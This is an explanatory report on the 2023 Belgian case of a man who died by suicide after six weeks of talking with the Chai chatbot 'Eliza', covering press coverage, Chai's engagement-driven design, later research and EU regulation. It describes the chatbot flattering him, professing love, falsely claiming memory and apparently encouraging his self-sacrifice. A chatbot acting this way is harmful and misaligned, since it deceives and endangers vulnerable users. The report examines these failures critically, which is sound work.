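# RTBF's coverage of the 2023 "Eliza" chatbot suicide case in Belgium

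## The death and La Libre's report

On 28 March 2023 La Libre, a French-language Belgian daily, reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called "Eliza". The chatbot ran on Chai, an app from the US start-up Chai Research. The man's widow told the newspaper that without those conversations he would still be alive. Other Belgian and foreign outlets picked up the story. RTBF, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Belgium, invited Mathieu Michel, the federal state secretary for digitalisation, to debate it.

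Nearly everything publicly known about the man comes from one article, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). People in Belgium who are thinking about suicide can call the Suicide Line on 1813 or the English-language CHS helpline on 02 648 40 14.

### Pierre and Claire

The newspaper gave the man and his widow the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire. Claire wanted to keep her two young children out of the press, but she also wanted to speak so that other people would not go through what her husband had. She was vague about the date of his death, which was some weeks before the interview.

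Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector. He began a doctorate with his employer's encouragement, but he lost enthusiasm, and the results of his last publication disappointed him. He put the thesis aside and turned to climate change, which he studied as thoroughly as everything else. He read Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer who writes on energy and climate, and Pablo Servigne, who writes on the collapse of industrial societies. He kept *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the planet's finite resources, within reach. Claire said his "eco-anxiety", a persistent fear about the state of the environment, began about two years before she spoke to La Libre. In time he stopped believing that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology, above all in artificial intelligence. He withdrew from his family into his reading and became very religious.

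About a year earlier, he had gone through a bad period, and Claire had pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment and, as Claire remembered it, told him he was an eccentric. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), a follow-up in the Dutch-language daily De Standaard, also reported a history of psychological difficulties. He used the chatbot only in the last six weeks of a decline that had lasted about two years, which later added to doubts about how much it had contributed.

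Pierre told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up and not to worry. At first she paid little attention. Then she saw him typing on his phone and laptop more and more feverishly, morning and evening, until he seemed to have time for nothing else. She compared the chatbot to a drug and called it his confidante. She learned what the conversations contained only after his death, when the family found them saved on his computer and phone.

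### What the conversations contained

La Libre's journalist read those conversations. They began soberly, with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and how new technology might address either. Eliza answered every question and almost always followed Pierre's reasoning. It flattered him, never contradicted him and, according to La Libre, seemed to push him further into his worries.

The chatbot's later replies were stranger. When Pierre worried about what would happen to his wife and children, it told him they were dead. It expressed attachment to him, told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and promised to stay with him forever. Pierre increasingly treated it as a person. Claire said the exchanges turned mystical at one point, when Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence.

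By Claire's account, that idea came from Pierre. La Libre faulted the chatbot for doing nothing to stop him. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*, an English summary by the national news agency, similarly says that he shared suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not try to dissuade him. De Standaard went further, writing that the chatbot seemed to encourage the sacrifice. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) stated outright, based on the widow's statements and the chat logs, that it had encouraged him to end his life. AI Incident Database's *Incident 505*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, says the same. Belga also described the lines about love more strongly than La Libre did. In La Libre's version, the chatbot compared itself with Claire in answer to a question from Pierre, whereas Belga described it as trying to convince him.

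These differences are hard to settle without the full logs, because La Libre printed only scattered lines and one short continuous excerpt from six weeks of messages. Readers can be fairly confident that the chatbot generally agreed with the man and professed affection for him, since the journalist had the logs and the quoted lines fit that pattern. It is much less clear how often the chatbot wrote such things, or whether it ever wrote anything that contradicted the pattern.

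### How the story reached the newspaper

The family reached the press through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethical, legal and sustainability aspects of AI at Vlerick Business School. She had appeared on *Terzake*, a current affairs programme on Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, VRT, to discuss the rise of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched the previous November. She argued that society should be able to demand more accountability and transparency from the technology giants. Claire's father heard her and emailed her about what had happened to his daughter and son-in-law. De Ketelaere was shocked and agreed to meet Claire and her parents, then put them in touch with La Libre.

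The interview lasted a good two hours. Claire's parents and De Ketelaere were there, as the journalist Pierre-François Lovens noted in the introduction to a second piece that ran the same day, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). In that piece, De Ketelaere gave her own reading of the logs. She was therefore the newspaper's route to the family, a witness to the interview and its expert commentator, which is a lot to rely on one person for in a story of this kind.

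Besides the family and the saved conversations, La Libre drew on the opinion of a psychiatrist whom Pierre had consulted from time to time (not the one at the emergency department). The newspaper reported that this psychiatrist was very shocked by the news and shared Claire's feeling that Pierre would not have died if not for Eliza. It did not quote the psychiatrist directly or give any clinical details. Belga's summary described the occasional consultations as treatment, which makes the opinion sound better grounded than La Libre's wording supports.

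In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), published the week after La Libre's report, VRT's technology and society specialist Tim Verheyden wrote that VRT and the magazine Knack had also known of the case for weeks. He explained that VRT had sent background questions, including some about the man's mental health, to the AI expert acting as the family's go-between. The expert dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT took no part in the interview with the widow. La Libre alone therefore produced the account that reached the public in March, with the family's cooperation.

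### Chai and the model behind Eliza

Chai offers its users company through characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Vice found a "possessive girlfriend" and a "rockstar boyfriend" among them. The app does not present itself as a mental health service. When De Standaard tried it, the free version allowed 70 messages a day and repeatedly prompted the user to subscribe for €14 a month. The company behind it was officially based in Palo Alto and had only a handful of employees, but its co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the app had 5 million users.

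Anyone can add a character to the app. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai Research, describes the steps. The user picks keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", uploads a picture, chooses a name and publishes the character for others to talk to. Eliza was the app's default character, but Vice also found several user-made characters of the same name with different personalities. La Libre's account does not make clear which Eliza Pierre was writing to.

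All of these characters run on the same language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a conversation, the model predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats until it has written a whole reply. A character like Eliza is this shared model plus a description of who it should play.

Chai built its model from GPT-J, a language model that EleutherAI released in 2021. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao had founded EleutherAI on the chat platform Discord in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI kept under its own control. GPT-J has six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was the largest publicly available model of its type at release, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J*. Anyone could download and adapt it. EleutherAI states on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that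 GPT-J is not a product in itself and is not meant for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation.

Chai fine-tuned its language model by training it further on novels and other literature. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), another paper by the company, explains that ordinary conversational data had made the replies bland. The researchers then added a selection step, in which the language model drafts several replies to each user message, four by default. A second, smaller model scores the drafts, and the app sends the one with the highest score. The researchers trained the smaller model on millions of logged replies, labelled by what the user had done next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back.

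In one live test, this scoring made conversations about 51% longer on average. In a thirty-day trial, a version that also predicted whether users would ask for a replacement reply raised the share of new users still active on day thirty by about 30%, compared with a group without any scoring. Irvine and colleagues published these results in March 2023, the month of La Libre's report. Chai was testing the scoring on only some groups of users, so it is unclear from the paper whether it affected Pierre's conversations. The scoring favours replies that keep people writing rather than agreement or tenderness as such, though a flattering reply could plausibly score well with a lonely user.

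Thomas Rialan, another Chai co-founder, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. After learning of the death, Chai added a message referring users to a helpline.

### The older ELIZA

The chatbot shares its name with ELIZA, a program that answered typed sentences. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the early 1960s. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained that he had named it after Eliza, the flower seller who learns to speak like a lady in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, because a "teacher" could keep improving the program's language too.

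Weizenbaum's ELIZA followed simple rules. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, the program looked for a keyword in the user's text and returned it in a phrase or question. If it found none, it used a stock line such as "please go on". Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist. He later explained that a psychiatrist can ask a patient to talk about the San Francisco fishing fleet without anyone wondering why he knows nothing about it, so the program's lack of knowledge would not spoil the illusion. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people and machines converse and how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, rather than a companion or even a chatbot.

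People still confided in it, which alarmed Weizenbaum. He wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding and feelings. Chai's character is probably named after the old program, which Irvine and colleagues cite as an early example of its kind, but the two work in entirely different ways. The 1960s ELIZA could only repeat users' words back to them or prompt them for more, whereas a language model can write that it loves someone.

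### The confusion with ChatGPT

Eliza used GPT-J, but many early readers thought the man had been talking to ChatGPT. The mistake goes back to La Libre's main article, which introduced Eliza as a chatbot using ChatGPT technology. On the same day, the newspaper's editorial, *S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer* (Lovens, 2023), described the technology as "similar" to ChatGPT, and the introduction to the De Ketelaere interview correctly named GPT-J.

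Some coverage wrongly identified the chatbot's underlying technology as ChatGPT rather than GPT-J. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) made this error in its headline, although its text named GPT-J. On 29 March, the newspaper corrected an earlier statement that OpenAI had developed the chatbot's technology. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, names GPT-J in the summary but still refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the explanation below.

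The mistake was easy to make that spring. By the editorial's count, ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and for most readers it stood for the whole technology. EleutherAI had also modelled GPT-J on GPT-3, an OpenAI predecessor of ChatGPT. But OpenAI had no part in GPT-J or Chai, and the products differed in an important way. Vice pointed out that ChatGPT's makers had trained it not to present itself as a being with emotions, while Chai had worked to make its characters more emotional.

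## What RTBF reported and debated

According to VRT's Tim Verheyden, RTBF planned a discussion about the impact of chatbots, prompted partly by the man's death, with Mathieu Michel taking part. Verheyden mentioned the programme, due that evening, in an article explaining why VRT had not interviewed the widow.

Verheyden also wrote that La Libre's report had come out "last week". La Libre published it on Tuesday 28 March, so if he meant the previous calendar week, the broadcast fell between Monday 3 April and Sunday 9 April. He did not name the programme, its presenter, any other guests or the question they were to discuss. Because he wrote before the broadcast, his article gives no evidence of what Michel said on air or whether the debate went ahead as planned. It also gives no information about RTBF's own articles and news bulletins on the death.

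The Brussels Times reported that the family had spoken with Michel the week before the story broke, and Belga quoted him calling the death "a grave precedent". He made that comment in the first days of the coverage, so it doesn't show what he told RTBF's audience.

Verheyden's description suggests that RTBF treated the death as one reason among others to discuss chatbots in general, rather than as a mental-health story about a man whose condition had worsened over two years or a consumer-safety story about an app that did not refer a user in distress to a helpline. The choice of guest also suggests this, since Michel was responsible for digital policy rather than health. But the description is one sentence from another broadcaster about one debate, and debate programmes tend to cover broader topics than news reports. RTBF's newsroom may have covered the death differently when it first reported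 it.

### The news that week

La Libre had connected the death to the wider argument about AI from the first day. In the editorial of 28 March, Lovens cited Pattie Maes, a Belgian researcher at MIT, who wanted to slow AI development to give people time to think about its effects on society. He concluded that AI had become too important to leave to engineers, developers and entrepreneurs.

A much larger appeal for delay made the news the next day. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only two weeks earlier. The letter's signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. At the end of the week, Lovens (2023) reported in *Des risques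 majeurs pour l'humanité* that the signatories wanted safety systems and new regulators who could deal with the economic and political disruption they expected from AI. The proposal was controversial from the start, in Europe as well as the United States.

The American psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, linked the two stories when he shared the news of the Belgian death on Twitter with a plea to stop pretending there were no risks. Verheyden mentioned both the letter and Marcus's post just before he announced Michel's appearance on RTBF.

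On Friday 31 March, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models, and had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. It also cited a data breach on 20 March involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. It further objected that although ChatGPT was meant for people over 13, OpenAI did not check users' ages, so younger children could receive unsuitable replies. The authority gave the company 20 days to explain what it would do about these problems. Otherwise, OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

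Neither the pause nor the Italian block would have had much effect on Eliza. Eliza ran on GPT-J, which was far weaker than GPT-4 and already in circulation, so a pause in training more powerful systems would not have changed the app. The Italian order applied only to OpenAI and dealt with personal data and the protection of minors, whereas Pierre was an adult who had become attached to a chatbot.

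A closer parallel came the month before, in February, when the same Italian authority blocked Replika, a chatbot that users can customise. Lovens described Replika as the same type of app as the one Pierre had used, and said some users had complained of messages that bordered on sexual harassment.

Verheyden also cited cases of emotional involvement with chatbots. In one, the American journalist Kevin Roose talked with a chatbot that spoke of love and said it wanted to be human. Another, from a Washington Post story, involved someone who fell in love with a chatbot that stopped returning those feelings after a software update. These cases resemble Pierre's conversations more than the week's two biggest AI stories do. If the RTBF debate followed the headlines, it could easily have spent most of its time on ChatGPT and little on companion apps like Chai.

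By the end of that week, La Libre, which had broken the story, had also published a stronger claim about the chatbot's role. On 28 March the newspaper had faulted the chatbot for not stopping Pierre. Three days later, Lovens wrote in a weekly round-up that Eliza had incited Pierre to end his life. Lovens had worked on the original story, so he may have been relying on messages that the newspaper did not print, or he may simply have compressed a complicated story into one sentence. The stronger claim appeared before the probable date of RTBF's debate.

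## What experts said and what the evidence shows

Mieke De Ketelaere, who had put the family in touch with La Libre, was also the newspaper's expert source on the chatbot's behaviour. She had read the conversations and told Lovens that the early ones were fairly standard. She grew suspicious when Eliza's replies began to include exclamation marks and casual remarks, such as a complaint about work. At first she thought a developer might be typing the replies.

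She then followed online discussions among the chatbot's creators. She learned that the rules barred them from writing replies in real time, but that they could import extracts from human conversations to make the chatbot sound more like a person. They could also give it traits such as jealous, naive, controlling or loving, which shaped its style.

Parts of her account are doubtful. She still spoke of someone having fun with Pierre through the chatbot, and she placed the developers on the "dark web", although Chai was an ordinary app that anyone could download. No published evidence shows that a person was steering Eliza's replies to him, and a language model trained on novels can produce chatty, emotional lines on its own. The personality traits are better documented, since they match the keywords Lu and colleagues describe.

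### Agreement and attachment

La Libre wrote that it was as if someone had programmed Eliza to reinforce Pierre's convictions and moods. A simpler explanation is that a language model will probably predict more of the same when one speaker despairs and the other sympathises.

Chai's selection step could have strengthened this tendency. Users could press a button to replace a reply they disliked, and in one version of the scoring, Irvine and colleagues counted every replaced reply as bad. People probably replace replies that annoy them more often than replies that flatter them, though the labels don't record why users replaced a reply. Even after an upgrade, the scoring model processed only the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each conversation. If Chai used it in Pierre's chats, it ranked replies without information about how he had changed over six weeks.

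In Daily Science's *Chatbots et santé mentale* (2026), Belgian clinical psychologist Zoé Dewinter describes a similar tendency in today's chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, which confirms what they already believe. She estimates that about half of her patients now talk openly about their exchanges with chatbots, though this figure covers only one practice. Her reasons for the trend are familiar: an appointment can be weeks or months away, and many people fear being judged by those close to them. She thinks a chatbot can help someone calm down at two in the morning, but she is more worried about relationship problems, where constant agreement can produce bad advice.

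Pierre came to treat Eliza as a person, and agreement alone does not explain why. De Ketelaere pointed to ways the chatbot passed itself off as one. For instance, it claimed to remember earlier discussions, which she called a lie because a chatbot does not remember. Her statement is a little too strong, since Vice found that people who made characters on Chai could give them facts to remember. But storing facts is very different from having a shared past, which is what a chatbot's claim to remember suggests to a lonely reader.

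Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, spoke to Vice about Koko, a mental health non-profit that had tried a chatbot on people seeking counselling. She said that a language model generates text that sounds plausible given its training data and the prompt, but has no empathy and doesn't understand the language it produces or the situation it is in. Because the text sounds plausible, people are likely to give it meaning, and she concluded that using such a program in sensitive situations means taking "unknown risks". Although Bender was not discussing Eliza, her argument fits the Belgian case well. When Pierre offered to sacrifice himself for the planet, the model could only continue the text, and characters in the novels Chai had trained it on may well respond to such an offer solemnly.

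This is the ELIZA effect, and it can occur even when people know they are talking to a program. Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot, but he still confided in it and asked it about love. Dewinter advises people to avoid asking a chatbot what it "thinks" or "imagines", because the wording makes it easier to forget that the machine does not think or feel. The advice is sensible, but it would probably not have been enough for someone in Pierre's state.

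### Testing before launch

De Ketelaere objected mainly that companies were launching chatbots without first studying their effects on users. She compared chatbots with medicines, which manufacturers must test for side effects before selling. She said developers were racing each other towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. She also thought the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up. Instead, the exchange continued as if nothing had happened.

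Chai did test its chatbots on the public. For their thirty-day trial, Irvine and colleagues split new users into groups of at least 10,000. They measured only engagement, on the assumption that captivated users talk longer and come back, so Pierre's dependence on Eliza would have counted as a success. De Ketelaere's comparison with medicines therefore holds, except that Chai did run trials but did not look for side effects.

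Chai's later work on safety had a similar weakness. In June 2023, Lu and colleagues proposed tracking safety by the share of words in users' conversations that fell into categories such as self-harm, violence, hate speech and sexual content. The share dropped after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. But a word count is a poor test of what went wrong with Eliza, because it would flag a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline and may miss a tender reply that accepts a man's plan to sacrifice himself. The paper does not mention the Belgian death.

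### Chai's response and the journalists' tests

Before Chai changed the app, journalists tested it for De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). They created a character and wrote to it as if they were depressed. It tried to cheer them up a few times, then moments later encouraged suicide. The app showed no warning or referral in that conversation or in their earlier ones on the subject. It already had a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off.

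The newspaper sent a screenshot to Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan at the end of the week before La Libre's report. He replied that the chatbots were meant to be friends, that the company had never intended to harm anyone, and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning, which he said had been appearing since Monday, apparently 27 March, the day before the story broke.

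William Beauchamp, the other co-founder, told Vice that the company had worked around the clock from the moment it heard about the death. It is unclear whether news of the death, De Standaard's screenshot, or both prompted the change. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023) reports that Chai also told La Libre it was improving the chatbot, and gives the new message as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

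Beauchamp described the feature as a helpful text displayed underneath the conversation, as on Twitter or Instagram. Such a notice does not change the chatbot's reply. When Vice tested the app after the change, it could still produce very harmful content about suicide. The article is inconsistent about how easily this happened, since it says at the top that the chatbot needed very little prompting and further down that the journalists had explicitly asked for help with suicide.

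These tests are good evidence that the app lacked a basic safeguard in March 2023 and that the first repair was incomplete. They are weaker evidence about Pierre's case, because the journalists were playing a part, De Standaard used a character it had made itself, and the same model can answer the same message differently each time. A few conversations can show that a chatbot can give a harmful reply, but not how often it does or whether it gave one to Pierre.

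### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Claire and the psychiatrist believed that Eliza had led to Pierre's death. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, expressed a similar view in the newspaper Le Soir, which Vice quoted. Dewitte said an extremely strong emotional dependence had led the man to suicide, and that the conversations showed how few protections the chatbot had.

Tim Verheyden of VRT argued in the article that announced RTBF's debate that a direct link between the chatbot and the suicide was hard to prove, because La Libre had published only a very small part of six weeks of conversations. He wrote that the published excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot did not stop the man. He doubted that people should expect software to do that, but agreed that a chatbot could refer users to suicide prevention services and that this safeguard was missing. He thought some people were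 pushing a slightly too simple story.

VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether the man had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have had a psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), and whether he was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary called the questions sensational and intrusive, and said the purpose was to discuss thoroughly how to prevent another death, which safeguards to build in, how to give chatbots a higher legal risk rating and how to teach people about the dangers, not to examine the man's own case. VRT withdrew from the interview over this, though Verheyden added that it was no longer welcome anyway.

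The family had every right to keep medical details private, but the intermediary's reason is weak as an argument about prevention. A prompt referral to a helpline might have been the most useful safeguard if Pierre was depressed. But if he was losing touch with reality, the more urgent problem was that the chatbot went along with his beliefs, which a helpline message would not have changed. It is hard to choose the right safeguard without knowing which it was. Press reports of his earlier difficulties gave part of the answer but left questions about psychosis and medication open.

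Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the chatbot failed to help Pierre, that it made his mental state worse, and that he would have lived if he had not used it.

Showing that the chatbot failed to help requires the messages in which the man brought up suicide, the chatbot's replies, and some knowledge of what the app displayed alongside them. The conversations that La Libre's journalist and De Ketelaere read, together with De Standaard's test of the app, provide most of this evidence. Even Verheyden accepted that the chatbot failed to help.

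To show that the chatbot made him worse, one would need the complete, dated conversations and an independent record of his condition, such as medical notes or his family's week-by-week observations, to see whether the conversations or his condition changed first. The published material, including the mystical turn in the conversations, fits that claim, but it also fits the opposite order, in which his health was already failing, his messages became stranger, and the chatbot followed him. Both could be true, each reinforcing the other, and that seems the most plausible reading.

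A fuller log can also correct the impression left by a few striking lines. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the chat log of Sophie Rottenberg, an American woman who died after confiding in the chatbot. She had instructed it to act as her therapist, using a prompt someone had shared online, but the log shows that she mostly used it as a personal assistant, for recipes, job applications and a name for her puppy. Readers can't tell from the excerpts in La Libre how much of Pierre's six weeks of chats also dealt with everyday matters.

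No chat log could prove the claim that he would have lived, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best available evidence would be a clinician's judgement of how great his risk was before he first wrote to Eliza, based on his history, his treatment and any earlier crisis. The psychiatrist may have been able to give one, but La Libre reported only that the psychiatrist shared Claire's feeling. Claire knew him far better than anyone else who spoke publicly, so her conviction deserves weight. But she discovered the conversations after his death, when it is very hard not to read everything in them as leading to it.

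His earlier troubles do not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause, because someone who is already vulnerable may be especially susceptible to a bad influence. On the public evidence, Eliza probably contributed to his decline, but it is unknown whether he would have survived without it.

Two later accounts dropped this uncertainty without new evidence about what happened. A month after the death became public, The Markup presented one of the chatbot's declarations of love as a reply to suicidal thoughts, although La Libre had printed the line in a different context. The OECD entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", states that the death "directly resulted" from the use of the chatbot.

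### Research since 2023

In 2023 there was little research to compare the case with. Psychiatrists have since begun writing about "AI psychosis", an informal label for delusions that develop or deepen during long use of a chatbot. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, explain it with the stress-vulnerability model. In this standard account, psychosis emerges when an already vulnerable person is under more stress than they can cope with.

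According to Hudon and Stip, a chatbot can add to a user's stress. It is available all night, which can keep users awake, and it can take the place of people who would have contradicted them. It also tends to confirm beliefs that a therapist would gently question, so it works against cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to test their beliefs against reality. They list the ELIZA effect as part of the problem, because users who credit a chatbot with empathy invest more in it. Much of this resembles Claire's description of her husband, but Hudon and Stip say they make no causal claims, and many of the cases they draw on are anecdotal.

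In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. The researchers labelled the messages with a language model and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest.

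Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. So the pattern La Libre described, with flattery, professed love and no resistance, was not unique to Eliza or to Chai's small model. The study cannot show how common the pattern is, because the researchers recruited people who had already reported harm, many through a support group, and kept only logs with signs of delusion. They also could not tell whether talk of love prolonged the conversations or heavy use led to such talk.

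*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the same material in an experiment that separates the chatbot's part from the user's more cleanly. It gave newer language models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users. The model being tested wrote its own reply to each user message, and another model judged that reply. The new replies were never added to the conversation, so every model received the same user messages.

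The newer models endorsed delusions less often than the chatbots in the original conversations, partly because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original replies were bad. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of those replies, did better when they ran it again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of cases, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations and 5.0% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Larger and later models were not consistently better.

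In the finding closest to Pierre's case, the models responded worse when the conversation was longer. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, compared with 41.1% when another 350 earlier messages preceded the same kind of exchange. Only long conversations could supply that many messages, so the two sets may not match perfectly, and the judging model agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. Still, a longer history seems to worsen a chatbot's replies as well as reflect a user's decline. That makes it more plausible that six weeks of conversation harmed Pierre, although GPT-J was a much older and weaker model than those in the experiment.

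There is less evidence on what happens to users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. They also cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. Chai had built Eliza to entertain people and keep them talking, so the trial is not evidence that Eliza was safe. It does suggest that a chatbot's effect on a distressed person depends heavily on its design.

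## The calls for regulation and what followed

Mathieu Michel, who had already spoken with the family, responded on the day La Libre published its report and called the death a serious precedent. According to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wrote in a press release that the immediate task was to identify the responsibilities that may have led to the death. He added that people still had to learn to live with algorithms, but that no technology could let "content publishers" escape their responsibility.

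He also wanted the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence that had been in preparation for two years, to assign a higher level of risk to certain applications. He announced a working group to study the draft and propose changes. In the longer term, The Brussels Times reported, he wanted to help people understand what they come across online, including chatbots and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio and video).

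"Content publishers" is an awkward term for the companies behind a chatbot, and Michel did not say whether he meant EleutherAI, Chai or the users who write characters.

### The academics' appeal and the draft law

In the same week, about fifty Belgian academics called on EU member states and members of the European Parliament to strengthen the AI Act, Lovens reported on 31 March. He didn't give the appeal's title or name the academics, but it was probably the open letter *We are not ready for manipulative AI* from the university KU Leuven. Their request was more practical than the pause letter's, because the EU was already negotiating the Act and the Belgian government had a say in it.

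The European Commission's proposal contained little about chatbots. Cohen (2023) had analysed it the month before in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It would ban a few uses outright and set rules for "high-risk" systems on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots came under "limited" risk, so their makers would mainly have to tell users that they were dealing with a machine. For everything below that level, the Commission relied on voluntary codes.

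Two of the four proposed bans dealt with manipulation. One covered subliminal techniques, which use stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. The other covered systems that exploit a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age or physical or mental disability. Both bans applied only if the system materially distorted a person's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

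Probably neither ban would have applied to Eliza. Pierre could read every word the chatbot sent him, so nothing about it was subliminal. To apply the second ban, a regulator would have had to show that the app exploited a vulnerability due to a disability, and the public knows too little about his medical history to judge that.

Cohen thought the Commission had misunderstood what makes influence manipulative. Cohen used a definition from the scholars Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who describe manipulation as hidden influence that often exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Under this definition, the message can be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. For example, a tobacco company manipulates teenagers when it pays influencers to show cigarettes in posts the teenagers see. Cohen also objected to treating only certain groups as vulnerable, because machine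 learning can find and exploit weaknesses particular to one person.

Cohen's definition fits Chai's selection step better than the Commission's draft did. Users saw a reply, but they could not see that a second model might have picked it because it was likely to keep them writing. However, Chai wanted its users to talk more, and nobody has suggested that it wanted to steer anyone towards suicide. Much about this case would therefore have been open to dispute even under a ban built on Cohen's definition.

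### The Belgian parliament

Michel mentioned the case in the Chamber of Representatives' Justice committee on the afternoon of 7 June 2023. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), the full record of the meeting, lists three questions to him about AI: one on ChatGPT and privacy, one on safeguards and one on a moratorium. Only Erik Gilissen of the party Vlaams Belang, who had tabled the privacy question, was there to ask his.

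Michel told the committee that the family's story had touched him deeply and highlighted the dark side of uncontrolled AI. He said he could fully understand the call for a six-month pause. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, had settled its position on the AI Act six months earlier, when, he said, ChatGPT was not yet an issue. OpenAI had in fact released it a few days before that. Michel wanted to reopen the debate on risk levels in the coming talks with the European Parliament, and to make this a priority when Belgium took over the Council's presidency in early 2024.

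The week before, he had also proposed a European agency for algorithms to his EU colleagues. The agency would check that the applications people use work properly and make sure people are fully informed about them. Until the AI Act applied, he thought it best to stay vigilant and enforce the principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Michel mentioned a task force on threats, which he described as a result of Belgium's national AI plan, but not the working group he had announced in March. It is therefore unclear whether the working group proposed anything, or whether his call to reopen the risk levels came from it. There was also little room left to change the substance of the AI Act, because EU negotiators had reached a political deal on it in December 2023, weeks before the Belgian presidency began.

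Gilissen replied that readers share responsibility for working out whether a text is fiction, and that the serious danger lay in AI's misuse of personal data. He did not address the death. His argument is reasonable for invented news stories but less convincing for companion chatbots, where the danger lies more in attachment than in false information.

Two weeks later, the economy committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives decided to hold a hearing on the ethical and social aspects of AI, which took place on 20 September. The Chamber's short printed report, *Les aspects éthiques et sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), lists six speakers: a philosopher of technology from KU Leuven, a representative of Amnesty International, two officials from the data protection authority, an expert from the technology industry federation Agoria, and a Microsoft executive. The committee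 heard nobody from psychiatry or suicide prevention. The report does not mention Eliza and refers readers to a digital record for the discussion.

### A complaint under existing law

Michel and the academics were trying to improve a future law, whereas the *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), sent by email on 3 June, relied on Belgian law already in force. The complainants asked the economy minister to consider measures against Chai and asked the federal economy ministry to open an investigation. They argued that Chai's American base was no obstacle because, under its own terms of service, users from the EU were covered by the law of their home country.

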